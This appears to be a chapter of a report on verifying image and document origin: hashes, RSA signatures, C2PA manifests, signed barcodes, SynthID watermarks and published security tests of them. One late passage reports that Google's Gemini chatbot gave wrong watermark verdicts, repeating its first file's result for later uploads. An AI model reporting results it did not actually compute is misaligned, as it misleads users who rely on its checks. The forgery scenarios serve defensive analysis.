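Detectors infer a picture's origin, so they always make some mistakes. A digital signature lets the maker or issuer of a file state its origin in a form that others can check by calculation. The check has no threshold to set, and its result does not depend on how realistic a fake looks.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file of any length. A common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one letter or one pixel produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches a given hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same bank statement by comparing 64 characters.

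A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the statement and compute a new hash. A signature solves this with a *key pair*, two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. RSA, one of the methods that C2PA allows, can be shown with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key consists of 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the document's hash is 4. The signer raises the hash to the power of the private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

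4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public key:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

The result matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the document and its hash becomes 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. With such small numbers, a forger could find the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. C2PA requires RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, so a real key would use a number at least about 617 digits long instead of 33. No publicly known method can factor a number that large in a practical time.

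The calculation shows that the holder of the private key signed the file, but not who the holder is. A forger can create a key pair and attach a bank's name to it. A *certificate* is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular holder. A second authority may have certified the first, and so on up to one that the checking software already trusts. Web browsers confirm a website's identity in the same way.

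### How C2PA signs a picture

The public name for C2PA's signed records is Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists version 2.4 of the specification as current. Version 2.4 has the same building blocks as version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) describes in detail.

When a phone signs a photograph, its software first writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. They may include the phone's model, the time and place, and a small preview of the picture. The signer vouches for some assertions but can also include others from elsewhere, such as a caption the user typed. The signer also doesn't vouch for ordinary photo data stored outside the signed record. The signature can protect a GPS position stored there against later changes, but the signer has not confirmed that the position was right.

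The software must include an assertion that the file is new and a *hard binding*, which is an assertion with a hash of the file. The hard binding ties the record to this picture only. The hash leaves out the place where the record will go, because inserting the record would otherwise change the hash.

The software then writes a *claim*, a list of the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with the private key. One signature therefore protects every assertion. If someone changes the capture date, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they also update the hash, the signature fails verification.

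The software should also get a timestamp for the signature from an independent *timestamp authority*, which adds the time and signs the result. C2PA (2025) keeps a separate list of the timestamp authorities it trusts. A timestamp proves that the signature existed by a certain time, although the picture may be much older. Without one, the record stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.

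The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*. Software usually embeds the manifest in the picture file, but can also store it in a separate file or online.

Later edits add new manifests. C2PA recommends creating one at significant events, such as exporting a finished picture, and as rarely as possible otherwise. The new manifest starts by recording that someone opened an existing file, refers to the earlier version and lists the changes. The old manifest normally stays in the file, so a news photograph can have a chain of records from the newspaper's editing program back to the camera.

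The chain usually contains the old records but not the old picture, as C2PA explains in its introduction to the scheme. A validator therefore cannot recompute the old picture's hash. The editing program has to check the hash when it opens the file and record the result in the new manifest, so later viewers have to trust that the program worked correctly. The chain can also miss edits. If someone crops a picture in a program without C2PA support and then exports it from one with it, the new signature covers the cropped version, and its signer implicitly accepts a change that nobody recorded.

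In a picture of a sign, the location of an edit matters. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) shows how a program can record which area of a picture AI has changed. If that area is the placard in a protest photograph, the reader has good reason to doubt its words. A general note that AI was used could just as well mean that it only brightened the sky.

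### The validator's checks

A *validator* is software that checks a manifest and reports the result. It finds the newest manifest and uses the signer's public key to check the signature on the claim. It compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, then recomputes the picture's hash to see whether the picture has been changed. It also checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing and whether it leads back to an authority on a trust list.

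C2PA distinguishes between *valid* and *trusted* manifests. A valid manifest is intact and correctly signed, but a forger can produce one with a certificate from a home-made authority. A trusted manifest also has a certificate that leads back to the trust list. A viewer who sees only the word "valid" could easily put too much trust in the forger's manifest.

To sign with a certificate from this list, a company has to put its product through a conformance programme, which C2PA launched in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

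Since version 2.0 (January 2024), C2PA has intended the trust list for hardware and software, not people. A trusted signature can therefore show what kind of phone took a picture, but not who was holding it. A newspaper that wants to attach its name adds a separate identity assertion, signed with its own certificate. The IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers for this purpose. According to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), being listed involves no judgement about the quality or truth of what a publisher produces.

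Even a trusted manifest can contain false statements. Young and colleagues point out that the checks show whether a file has changed since signing, but not whether the signing software received accurate information. Researchers have also found security flaws, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) advises against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence.

### Marking generated pictures and vouching for photographs

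C2PA manifests have two main uses: companies mark the pictures from their generators, and camera makers or newspapers vouch for genuine photographs. A forger wants to remove the mark in the first case and to obtain a signature in the second.

The company's software marks a generated picture by writing an assertion that the file is new, with the time and the name of the tool. It adds a standard code, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means a trained model made the whole picture. Another code covers pictures that combine a photograph with AI-generated parts. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all add such manifests, according to IPTC.

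These marks are fairly dependable when present. A large company can sign on its own servers, where Young and colleagues consider the keys and software best protected. Most forgers also have no reason to label their work as AI-made, though someone might add the label to a genuine photograph to discredit it. But marking covers only pictures from companies that take part, which leaves out many fakes made with open-weight models and ordinary image editors.

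A signature on a genuine photograph has a better chance of surviving, because the photographer wants to keep it. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have released cameras that can sign, and Google has added signing to its Pixel phones. But the private key is stored in a device that a stranger owns. Young and colleagues consider signing on personal computers especially hard to secure, because the owner can modify any program, including the one that writes the assertions. Phones can detect some tampering, and expensive cameras may contain secure chips. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, a certificate can indicate how secure the signing device is. When Young and colleagues wrote, C2PA had not yet settled how to show this to viewers.

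### Missing marks

Most pictures have no manifest, and a simple calculation shows how little this reveals. Imagine a social media feed with 1,000 pictures, of which 50 came from generators and 950 from cameras. Suppose 20 of the generated pictures still have their marks and 10 of the photographs have a camera's signature. That leaves 970 pictures with neither, and 30 of them are generated:

30 ÷ 970 ≈ 3.1%

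In an example where 5% of all pictures are generated, the share among unmarked pictures is 3%, because some of the generated ones carry marks. Someone who treated every unmarked picture as a fake would be wrong 97% of the time.

If signing became normal and 90% of the photographs in the feed had signatures, only 95 genuine pictures would remain unmarked, and the generated share of unmarked pictures would rise to 30 of 125, or 24%. A missing signature would then be a reason to look more closely, but about three in four unmarked pictures would still be genuine.

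C2PA's advice on files without credentials is inconsistent. Its deployment guide recommends treating them "cautiously", while its introduction warns against judging a file by whether it has credentials, since adding them is optional. The introduction's advice fits better while so few photographs have credentials. Caution about an important claim is sensible whether or not the picture has them.

### One false notice in three files

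Suppose someone wants to start a false rumour that a bank has suspended withdrawals. They ask a commercial image generator for a photograph of a branch with a notice on its door that reads "Withdrawals suspended until Monday."

*The generated file* comes with a manifest. The validator finds that the picture matches its hash and that the generator's company signed the claim with a trusted certificate. The manifest includes a code that marks the picture as made entirely by a trained model. It doesn't prove that withdrawals are continuing, but it shows that no camera recorded that door, so the picture has no value as evidence. If the forger now changes "Monday" to "Friday" in a program without C2PA support and leaves the manifest in the file, the picture no longer matches its hash and the validator reports the mismatch.

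A screenshot of a signed picture is a new file without a manifest. A validator finds no credentials in it, as with most genuine photographs. A forger needs no technical skill to remove the manifest this way, and someone who only wants to share the picture may do so by accident. Many platforms also remove manifests from uploaded files.

C2PA addresses lost manifests with a *soft binding*, an identifier that can survive when the bytes of the file change. It can be a watermark in the pixels or a fingerprint, a code computed from the picture's general appearance. A service can use either to look up a stored copy of the manifest. But the screenshot won't match the hash in that manifest, so the service cannot tell from the hash whether someone only captured the picture or also altered the notice. Young and colleagues class such matches as low-confidence. They recommend offering these matches to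 investigators and, if the public sees them at all, distinguishing them clearly from full matches. A fact-checker can still learn a great deal from a watermark, as the SynthID results for the fakes of October 2026 showed.

A signed photograph of a printed notice is the hardest case. The forger prints the notice, tapes it to a bank's door and photographs it with a camera that signs its pictures. Every assertion can be accurate, including the camera model, the time and the place. The hash matches and the certificate is on the trust list, so the validator reports a trusted manifest even though the notice is false.

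The forger has not attacked the keys or the camera, so making either more secure would not help. C2PA's standard assertions include a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene was. A depth map might expose someone who photographed a picture on a flat screen, but it would not help here because the door is real and a genuine notice would be just as flat.

The signature makes the claim easier to investigate. If the manifest gives a place and time, a reporter can ask the branch what was on its door at that hour. A signed date would also make it harder to reuse the picture during another bank's troubles two years later. False descriptions of old footage are common, as the posts about Christmas markets showed, and an original capture date would contradict them. The viewer must still ask the bank whether the notice is true.

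### Signatures on the document itself

A signature from the issuer of a document can support the facts in it as well as the origin of the file, because the issuer knows those facts. A bank knows whether it has suspended withdrawals, and a restaurant knows what a customer paid for dinner. A camera maker knows neither, so its signature cannot support those facts.

To seal a PDF, a bank computes a hash of the file, signs the hash, and stores the signature and certificate inside the document. The customer's PDF reader repeats the calculation, and if someone has changed the balance, the hash no longer matches. If the issuers had sealed the original PDFs behind Ren and colleagues' forged loan files, each edited copy would have had either a broken seal or none. A lender that accepted only statements with intact seals could have rejected all of them without searching for inconsistent account numbers.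 But a print or photograph of the page has no seal, because the signature depends on the exact contents of the file.

A *signed barcode* solves that problem by storing the signed information in a visible pattern. India's Aadhaar identity system, which has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people, uses such codes. The government authority that runs it signs the holder's name, date of birth, gender, address and a small portrait, then encodes these details and the signature in a QR code on the holder's letter or card. An app that contains the authority's public key can scan the code, verify the signature and display the signed details and portrait without contacting a central database.

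A forger who changes the name on the card will be caught if someone makes this check. Changing only the printed name leaves the original name in the code, and the app displays it. Changing the name inside the code makes the signature fail. Signing the new name with another key also fails, because the app accepts only the authority's key. An image generator can draw a perfect card around the code, but it cannot compute the authority's signature for a new name. The enrolment figure shows how many people the system covers, but not how often anyone scans a card instead of just looking at it.

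The same method works for sums. Since 2017, Austria has required most cash registers to sign each receipt and print a machine-readable code containing the date, receipt number and amounts. The rule is meant to prevent tax evasion, but the signature also protects the total. Suppose the Marlow Street Grill, the invented restaurant from the earlier example, had such a register and the real bill was $31.50. An employee could ask an image generator for a picture of the receipt with a total of $73.44. Scanning the genuine code would still show $31.50, and an altered code would fail the signature check.

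A signed code protects only the fields it contains. If a bank signs the closing balance but not the list of payments, a forger can still delete a payment to a casino.

A *digital identity credential*, such as a mobile driving licence, is a set of signed fields that the holder keeps on a phone. In a common design, the issuer adds random data to each field so that nobody can guess its contents from the hash, hashes each field separately, and signs the list of hashes. The holder can then reveal a single field, such as being over 18, and the checker can compare its hash with the signed list without learning the holder's address.

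The phone also holds a private key, and the issuer includes the matching public key in the signed data. For each check, the checker's device sends a new random number and the phone signs it. A screenshot or recording of an earlier check won't work because it contains the response to a different number. The chips in many passports support a similar check.

| | Sealed PDF | Signed barcode | Digital identity credential |
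|---|---|---|---|
| What the issuer signs | The file | Selected fields | A list of hashes, one per field |
| Can be checked from a print or screenshot | No | Yes, if the code is legible | No |
| Protection against use by someone else | None | Only if the fields include something like a portrait | The phone's private key |

The barcode is the most practical option for expense claims and hospital bills, which people often send as photographs. It also avoids the main weakness of C2PA manifests, because its information survives a screenshot.

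### Copied codes, careless checks and unsigned papers

A forger can cut the code from a genuine receipt and paste it onto a picture of another, and the signature will still be correct. The fraud succeeds if the scanning app shows only a green tick, or if the clerk ignores the details beside it. A safer app would display the signed name and sum prominently, and the clerk would enter those instead of the printed ones.

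Comparing the fields does not help if someone copies the whole document. Two colleagues could claim the same dinner with the same genuine receipt. An employer can prevent this by recording the number of each receipt it has reimbursed, but two employers would have to share their records to notice a receipt submitted to both.

Signatures are also useless when the person checking a document accepts a picture of it without scanning anything. Passports already had chips when AI or Not obtained its fake passports from image generators, and a border officer with a chip reader would have rejected the fakes. But a company that asks new customers only for a photograph of the passport never reads the chip. It could require an app that does, but it would lose some customers whose phones or documents don't work with the app.

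A barcode can even help the forger, because many ordinary QR codes contain a web address, and a forger can print one that opens a convincing fake verification page. The parent with the photographed hospital bill might take this for proof. The code is useful only if the parent checks it with an app or website found independently, just as someone who calls the issuer should not use the telephone number on the document.

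Many issuers do not sign their documents digitally. A small clinic may print bills from a word processor, and a landlord may write a receipt by hand. Rejecting such papers would turn away honest people, but if an office accepts them, a forger can simply imitate an issuer that does not sign. Requiring signatures works best where a few large institutions issue the documents, as with bank statements and tax forms, and where the office knows which of them always sign.

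Signs in public places are the least suited to this remedy. A bank could put a code on its notices that includes the branch and dates in the signed data, but the code would probably be too small to scan in a photograph of the whole building. Protest placards have no issuer, and nobody keeps a register of what they say. Few protesters would want one. When someone has altered a photograph of a placard, as with the edited signs that read "Rapists Welcome", the photographer's original is the best evidence. If the photographer had a signing camera and published the file, the signature could show which version came from the camera, but not whether the protester meant the words or whether someone had handed out the placards to embarrass the march.

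### Privacy and exclusion

A detailed record of a picture's origin can endanger the photographer. Someone who photographs police violence may want viewers to know that the picture is genuine without revealing where they live or which other pictures came from the same phone. C2PA replies that credentials are voluntary, the core specification leaves out personal identity, and software can remove sensitive assertions from earlier manifests (*redaction*).

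Version 2.3 does not allow anyone to redact the list of edits or the hash of the picture, because a validator could not check the history without them. The new manifest records which kind of assertion was removed. Viewers need this to judge whether the removal was reasonable, but a hostile reader can also learn from it that there was, for example, a location to hide. Redacting one copy does not change earlier copies already in circulation.

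World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, based on research that ended in mid-2025, casts doubt on whether using C2PA will always remain voluntary. It warns that companies building C2PA into their products could override the privacy guidance. It also cites C2PA's own study of possible harms, which acknowledges that redacted information may remain accessible and that states could misuse the system. The study does not count people harmed, but the risks are serious because a government could require by law the identity assertions that C2PA made optional, and the technical specification cannot prevent that.

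Provenance data can also reveal what a user typed into an image generator. C2PA's guide for AI-made pictures shows how a manifest can include the prompt and any reference images. This would help an investigator learn how someone made a fake receipt, but it could also expose an honest user who typed a medical condition into a prompt and then shared the picture. A company can avoid this by recording only the tool and the fact that the picture is AI-made, which is enough for the mark.

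Signed documents involve a similar choice. Anyone who reads an Aadhaar code learns every field in it, even if they need only the name. A digital credential that reveals one field at a time is more private, but it requires a suitable phone. Unlike calling the issuer or searching its database, checking a signature offline does not tell the issuer where and when the holder used the document.

One objection to signed provenance is that it excludes people who cannot sign. Most cameras that sign images are expensive, and IPTC says a publisher's identity certificate costs several hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year. C2PA replies that its specification is royalty-free and that free software is available, but this helps a small newspaper with a programmer more than it helps a witness with an old phone.

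Being unable to sign a picture matters more if viewers distrust unsigned ones. C2PA says it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned media less, but IPTC hopes that missing credentials will eventually be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy. A forger loses nothing by leaving out a signature if viewers never expect one, but viewers who do expect signatures may dismiss genuine footage from people without access to the technology. Young and colleagues say this could happen to ordinary citizens' recordings of human rights abuses, and suggest that other evidence may then be needed to establish what the footage shows.

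The objection is strongest for public images, because anyone may be the only witness to an event. It is weaker for bank statements, since the bank can pay for signing and give every customer a signed copy. An office still needs another way to check documents from people whose bank does not sign them or who have only a paper copy. Calling the issuer is slower than checking a signature, but the customer needs no special equipment.

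## Security tests of Content Credentials and watermarks

A valid signature shows that a file is unchanged only if the signer's key is safe and the validator makes the right checks. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Enis Golaszewski and ten colleagues tested whether C2PA meets these conditions. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency.

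### Five security goals

The team used formal methods, in which researchers describe mathematically every message that the signing device, the timestamp authority and the validator exchange. A program then searches the possible exchanges for one in which a party that follows the rules accepts something false. The team also ran pictures through validators already in use and reviewed C2PA's conformance programme.

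Golaszewski and colleagues found only two security promises in the C2PA specification. They added three goals that they consider essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the manifest | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA |
| Timestamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp | The team |
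| Validator consistency | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists agree | The team |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect changes to any part of the file | The team |

They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five. They consider the underlying cryptography sound and attribute the faults to checks that validators may skip and information that the signature does not cover.

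The handling of *revocation* is the most serious fault because it undermines every goal. When someone steals or misuses a private key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, declaring that it should no longer be trusted. C2PA lets validators skip checking for revocation, so a conforming validator can accept a signature from a key that is known to be compromised. The check is optional to protect privacy, since the only method C2PA permits is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, which reveals to the service that somebody is examining a file from that signer. A validator could instead download the full list of revoked certificates and search it locally, which the team considers much better for privacy, but C2PA forbids this.

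The formal analysis showed that someone could replace the *timestamp* unnoticed. The device's signature cannot cover the timestamp, because the timestamp authority creates it later by signing that signature. The team replaced the timestamp on a real picture, and the validator displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the most likely misuse is making an old photograph look recent. A capture date among the signed assertions would still be protected, and the team suggests using signed assertions to record the time more securely.

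*Some parts of the file have no protection.* C2PA lets a signer exclude some data from the hash so that people can remove it later for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the GPS position. Young and colleagues changed the position in a Pixel photograph, and ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change. A reporter who used that location to decide which bank branch to call about a notice would call the wrong one. The team recommends that validators display only metadata that the signature protects.

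*Credentials expire.* A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature can stop working before that period ends. Many readers would probably take the failed check as a sign of tampering.

The team found pictures that one widely used validator marked valid and another marked invalid. Validators also gave conflicting results on whether AI had made a picture. A dishonest applicant could send a lender the result from whichever tool approved the file, so an office should run the check itself.

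None of the four examples in the team's summary involves changing the pixels of a signed picture while keeping its signature valid. Changing "Monday" to "Friday" on a signed photograph of a notice should therefore still break the signature. The faults mainly concern the date, the place and whether the signer deserves trust. But a forger with a compromised key can sign the altered picture again.

### The Nikon Z6 III

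On 27 August 2025, Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trust. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the fault was in one of the camera's shooting modes, and Horshack did not have to break the cryptography.

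Nikon had suspended the service by 5 September, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Horshack then got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, rather than a photograph of it on a screen. The suspension did not solve the problem, because it only stopped users from installing new certificates (PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025)). Cameras kept the certificates they already had, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other companies' checking sites still accepted the false pictures.

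Sources disagree about when Nikon revoked the certificates. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* quotes an announcement that it would revoke all of them, while the headline of Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* presents the revocation as under way. Golaszewski and colleagues date it to November 2025. Most likely, the press reported the announcement and Nikon carried it out later. But the November date does not fit the team's statement that Adobe's validator still accepted the signature "over six months later", because their summary is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November.

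Adobe's tool reported the signature on Horshack's AI picture as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming tool, reported it as invalid. Neither showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, a year after its launch (Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026)).

This flaw could have let a forger get a camera's signature for a generated picture of a bank notice without printing the notice or visiting the bank. The episode also hurt honest photographers, because once Nikon had revoked all the certificates, a validator that checked for revocation could mark their pictures as untrusted along with the false ones.

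As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a picture on a screen. This check might not have prevented Nikon's problem, because the pug picture entered the camera as data.

### C2PA's defence and later versions

C2PA does not seem to have replied publicly to the analysis, but earlier documents suggest it might call the Nikon case the failure of one product. In October 2025, C2PA distinguished its specification from the products that implement it, with separate requirements for file formats, signing tools and validators. That defence is fair for the camera's shooting mode, but not for the optional revocation checks or the replaceable timestamps, which come from the specification.

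Researchers also disagree about the conformance programme. Young and colleagues, whose employer Microsoft co-founded C2PA, write that the programme certifies products against the specification and governs how authorities issue and revoke certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on companies' own reports, that nobody examines a product's source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. Young and colleagues mostly praise the new security levels for signing certificates, which does not answer the complaint about validators. But Golaszewski and colleagues reviewed version 0.1 of the programme, and C2PA may have tightened it since.

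According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They still judge that both versions fail all five goals. An organisation that relies on C2PA could protect itself from the worst fault by choosing a validator that checks for revocation, which C2PA allows but does not require.

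### How an invisible watermark works

A manifest is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture, while a watermark is part of the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermarking system that Google had by then applied to more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID consists of two neural networks, an *encoder* and a *decoder*. After a generator has finished a picture, the encoder slightly changes its pixels. For example, it might raise one pixel's brightness from 200 to 201 on a scale of 255 and lower its neighbour's by one. Together, these changes form a pattern that the decoder can recognise. The pattern depends on the picture, so it is harder to copy to another one.

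The two networks learn together. During training, a program takes pictures with and without the watermark, changes them at random, for example by cropping or compressing them, and has the decoder judge which ones carry the mark. Training then adjusts the networks to reduce this total:

training error = mistakes on marked pictures + mistakes on unmarked pictures

The watermark must keep the visible difference between each original and its marked copy below a set limit. A higher limit would allow a stronger pattern that survives more damage, but people might see the pattern.

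The watermark decoder scores each picture, and the developers choose a threshold that produces an acceptable false alarm rate, as with any detector. But because the decoder looks for a pattern that was deliberately added, more realistic fakes don't make the watermark harder to read.

### Recovering a lost manifest

A watermark can also carry a short message. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to other companies, stores 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. That is far too little for a manifest with a preview and an editing history, but enough for an identification number that a validator can use to look up a stored copy of the manifest.

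If a website removes the manifest but leaves the picture unchanged, the picture still matches the hash in the stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues consider this match as reliable as an attached manifest. Compressing the picture or taking a screenshot of it breaks the match.

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of these depended on a matching C2PA hash. A watermark cannot provide that confidence alone because it is designed to survive changes. If a forger rewrites one word on a generated sign, the watermark may well remain. An investigator could still compare the altered sign with the preview in the recovered manifest to see which word had changed.

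Reading the number stored in a watermark is also harder than detecting the watermark. In the hardest version of Google's tests, SynthID-O read 98.07% of the individual bits correctly. A single wrong bit gives a different number, so a practical system has to use some of the 136 bits to correct errors.

### Google's tests of SynthID

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven versions of other watermarks. They marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and applied 30 kinds of change, including rotation, noise, compression, colour filters and added text. They set every system's threshold to give a false alarm rate of 0.1%, averaged over the most severe changes. The table compares SynthID-O with WAM, the Meta watermark with the next best overall scores.

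| Changes to the picture | SynthID-O, hit rate | WAM, hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None except resizing | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several changes combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

The low false alarm rate would greatly help the insurer in the earlier example, which had 100 fakes among 10,000 images. If every fake carried the watermark and the worst-case scores applied, the decoder would flag nearly all 100 fakes and about 10 genuine images. About 91% of flagged images would be fake, compared with 4% for the detector GAPL. If only half the fakes came from a generator that adds the mark, 83% of flagged images would still be fake, but the insurer would miss the unmarked half.

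These results come from Google, which developed SynthID-O and chose which changes to test. Google uses a different version in its own products. The comparison is still informative because Google tested all the systems on the same pictures with the same changes, and the lead over WAM is much too large to come from small differences in setup.

### Independent tests

In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute tested OpenAI's use of the SynthID watermark. Ali collected 200 pictures made with GPT Image 2 that people had posted on X in late April 2026, and 200 genuine photographs from Flickr. OpenAI's checking tool found the watermark in 36 of the generated pictures and in none of the genuine photographs.

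The 18% hit rate covers a period when OpenAI was only beginning to add the watermark. None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April had it, compared with 36 of the 55 (65%) posted from that day on. The other 19 may have been made before the change or may have lost their watermarks. X removes C2PA manifests, and all 200 pictures had lost theirs, but at least 36 watermarks survived posting.

The test produced no false alarms in 200 photographs, but that sample is too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.1%. Ali calculates that the true rate could be as high as 1.83%. By the same method, lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,700 genuine photographs with no false alarms.

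The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that SynthID identified a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell even after people had captured it in screenshots and posted it on several platforms. This shows that a screenshot, which always removes a manifest, does not always remove a watermark. A single case does not show how often watermarks survive.

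Deliberate removal is a harder test. *MarkNull* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, in which SynthID withstood a simpler attack but failed against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise failure rate, but the finding is plausible because Gowal and colleagues themselves write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive. A watermark is therefore more likely to expose a careless forger than a skilled one.

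The *MarkNull* experiment also relied on Google's chatbot Gemini to report whether the watermark was present, which Gemini has not always done correctly. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted and received contradictory answers. Schenk (2026) then found in *Warning* that when a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first file each time. It therefore reported a genuine photograph as watermarked if it was uploaded after a generated one, and a generated picture as unwatermarked if it was uploaded after a genuine one. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. The decoder may have worked correctly throughout, but users saw only Gemini's report of the result.

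### Why black-and-white documents are difficult

A watermark needs small differences in shade, which some documents do not have. In a *binary* image, every pixel is pure black or pure white, so its shade cannot be changed slightly, and turning a white pixel black may leave a visible speck. Converting a grey or coloured picture to black and white also removes the small changes that make up a watermark. Young and colleagues therefore note "a lack of robust techniques" for watermarking such images.

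Gowal and colleagues call black-and-white images a "tricky case" that researchers usually ignore. They mention similar trouble with sparse drawings and logos in a few uniform colours, and suggest leaving some nearly uniform images without a watermark. Their 99.72% figure came from photographs, which they chose as the most likely source of misinformation, so it may not apply to a page of print on a white background.

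Watermarks designed for text have their own problems. *CoreMark* (2025) tested three methods on 50 English documents and found that stronger marks survived screenshots better but were easier to see. Converting documents to pure black and white lowered performance in every scenario.

*TRACE* (2026) compares the main approaches to watermarking documents. Some methods slightly alter letter shapes, and these changes can survive printing, scanning and screenshots. Others flip individual black and white pixels, which works under controlled conditions but often fails when someone photographs the page. A third group changes the wording, which is unacceptable in a contract or a medical record. Altered letter shapes look most promising for documents, but an image generator would have to draw them accurately on every page.

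The limit affects some kinds of fake visual text more than others. A generated photograph of a crumpled receipt has shadows, paper texture and slight colour, which leave room for a watermark. The fake *Charlie Hebdo* cover of October 2026 contained plenty of lettering, and OpenAI's watermark still identified it. The risk is greatest for pages that an office scans, faxes or photocopies in black and white, and perhaps for plain screenshots. To measure that risk, researchers could generate several hundred watermarked receipts and forms, scan them at an office's usual settings and count how many watermarks are still detectable.

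### When the signature and the watermark disagree

C2PA manifests and watermarks are separate systems, and one picture can carry a manifest and a watermark that contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, made AI-generated pictures with valid manifests that described only ordinary editing, while a watermark in the pixels identified them as AI-made. They did not need to break any cryptography, because the specification does not require a signer to declare that AI made a picture.

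An AI-made picture can carry a manifest that describes it as an edited photograph. A validator that reads only the manifest would repeat that description, even if a watermark detector would identify the picture as AI-made. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no verification system in use compared the manifest with the watermark.

The researchers built a check that reads both the Content Credentials manifest and the watermark. It reports a conflict when a valid manifest does not mention AI but the watermark identifies the image as AI-generated. They tested it on 3,500 images derived from 500 generated pictures, including versions they had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot. The check classified all of them correctly.

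The perfect score shows that the comparison is easy to make, but the test conditions were favourable. The team used only one watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, and knew its 256-bit message in advance. They counted a watermark as present if at least three quarters of the bits matched. If an unmarked picture produced random bits, it would pass less than once in a trillion attempts, although Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits do not behave like fair coin tosses. The researchers also signed the manifests with their own certificate, so in C2PA's terms the manifests were valid but not trusted. A validator that enforced the trust list would not have accepted them.

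A file's Content Credentials and watermark can conflict without fraud. For example, a designer might edit a generated illustration in a program that does not detect its origin and records only the latest edits. Someone who receives such a file should ask the sender how it was made before drawing a conclusion. A forger can also avoid a conflict by removing the watermark.

### Genuine pictures that look AI-made

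Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. In the Nikon case, synthetic media was made to look genuine. Genuine media can also look synthetic even when all the recorded information is true. If an AI tool makes a trivial change to a genuine photograph, it may correctly record that AI was involved. A checker that reads only the watermark may then label the picture AI-generated or AI-modified, leaving viewers no way to judge how much of it is real.

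Someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph of a protest sign or a leaked letter by adding a watermark that falsely labels it as AI-generated. The label would make the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, look official. Readers may also trust it more than a detector's guess, because watermarks rarely produce false alarms.

Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers a small copy of the original and marking the area that AI changed. This requires a complete manifest, so a watermark without one offers much less protection.

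In another form of the attack, someone leaves the genuine picture unaltered and circulates an AI-made lookalike. A checker correctly identifies the lookalike as synthetic, and people conclude that the original is fake too. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against such claims.

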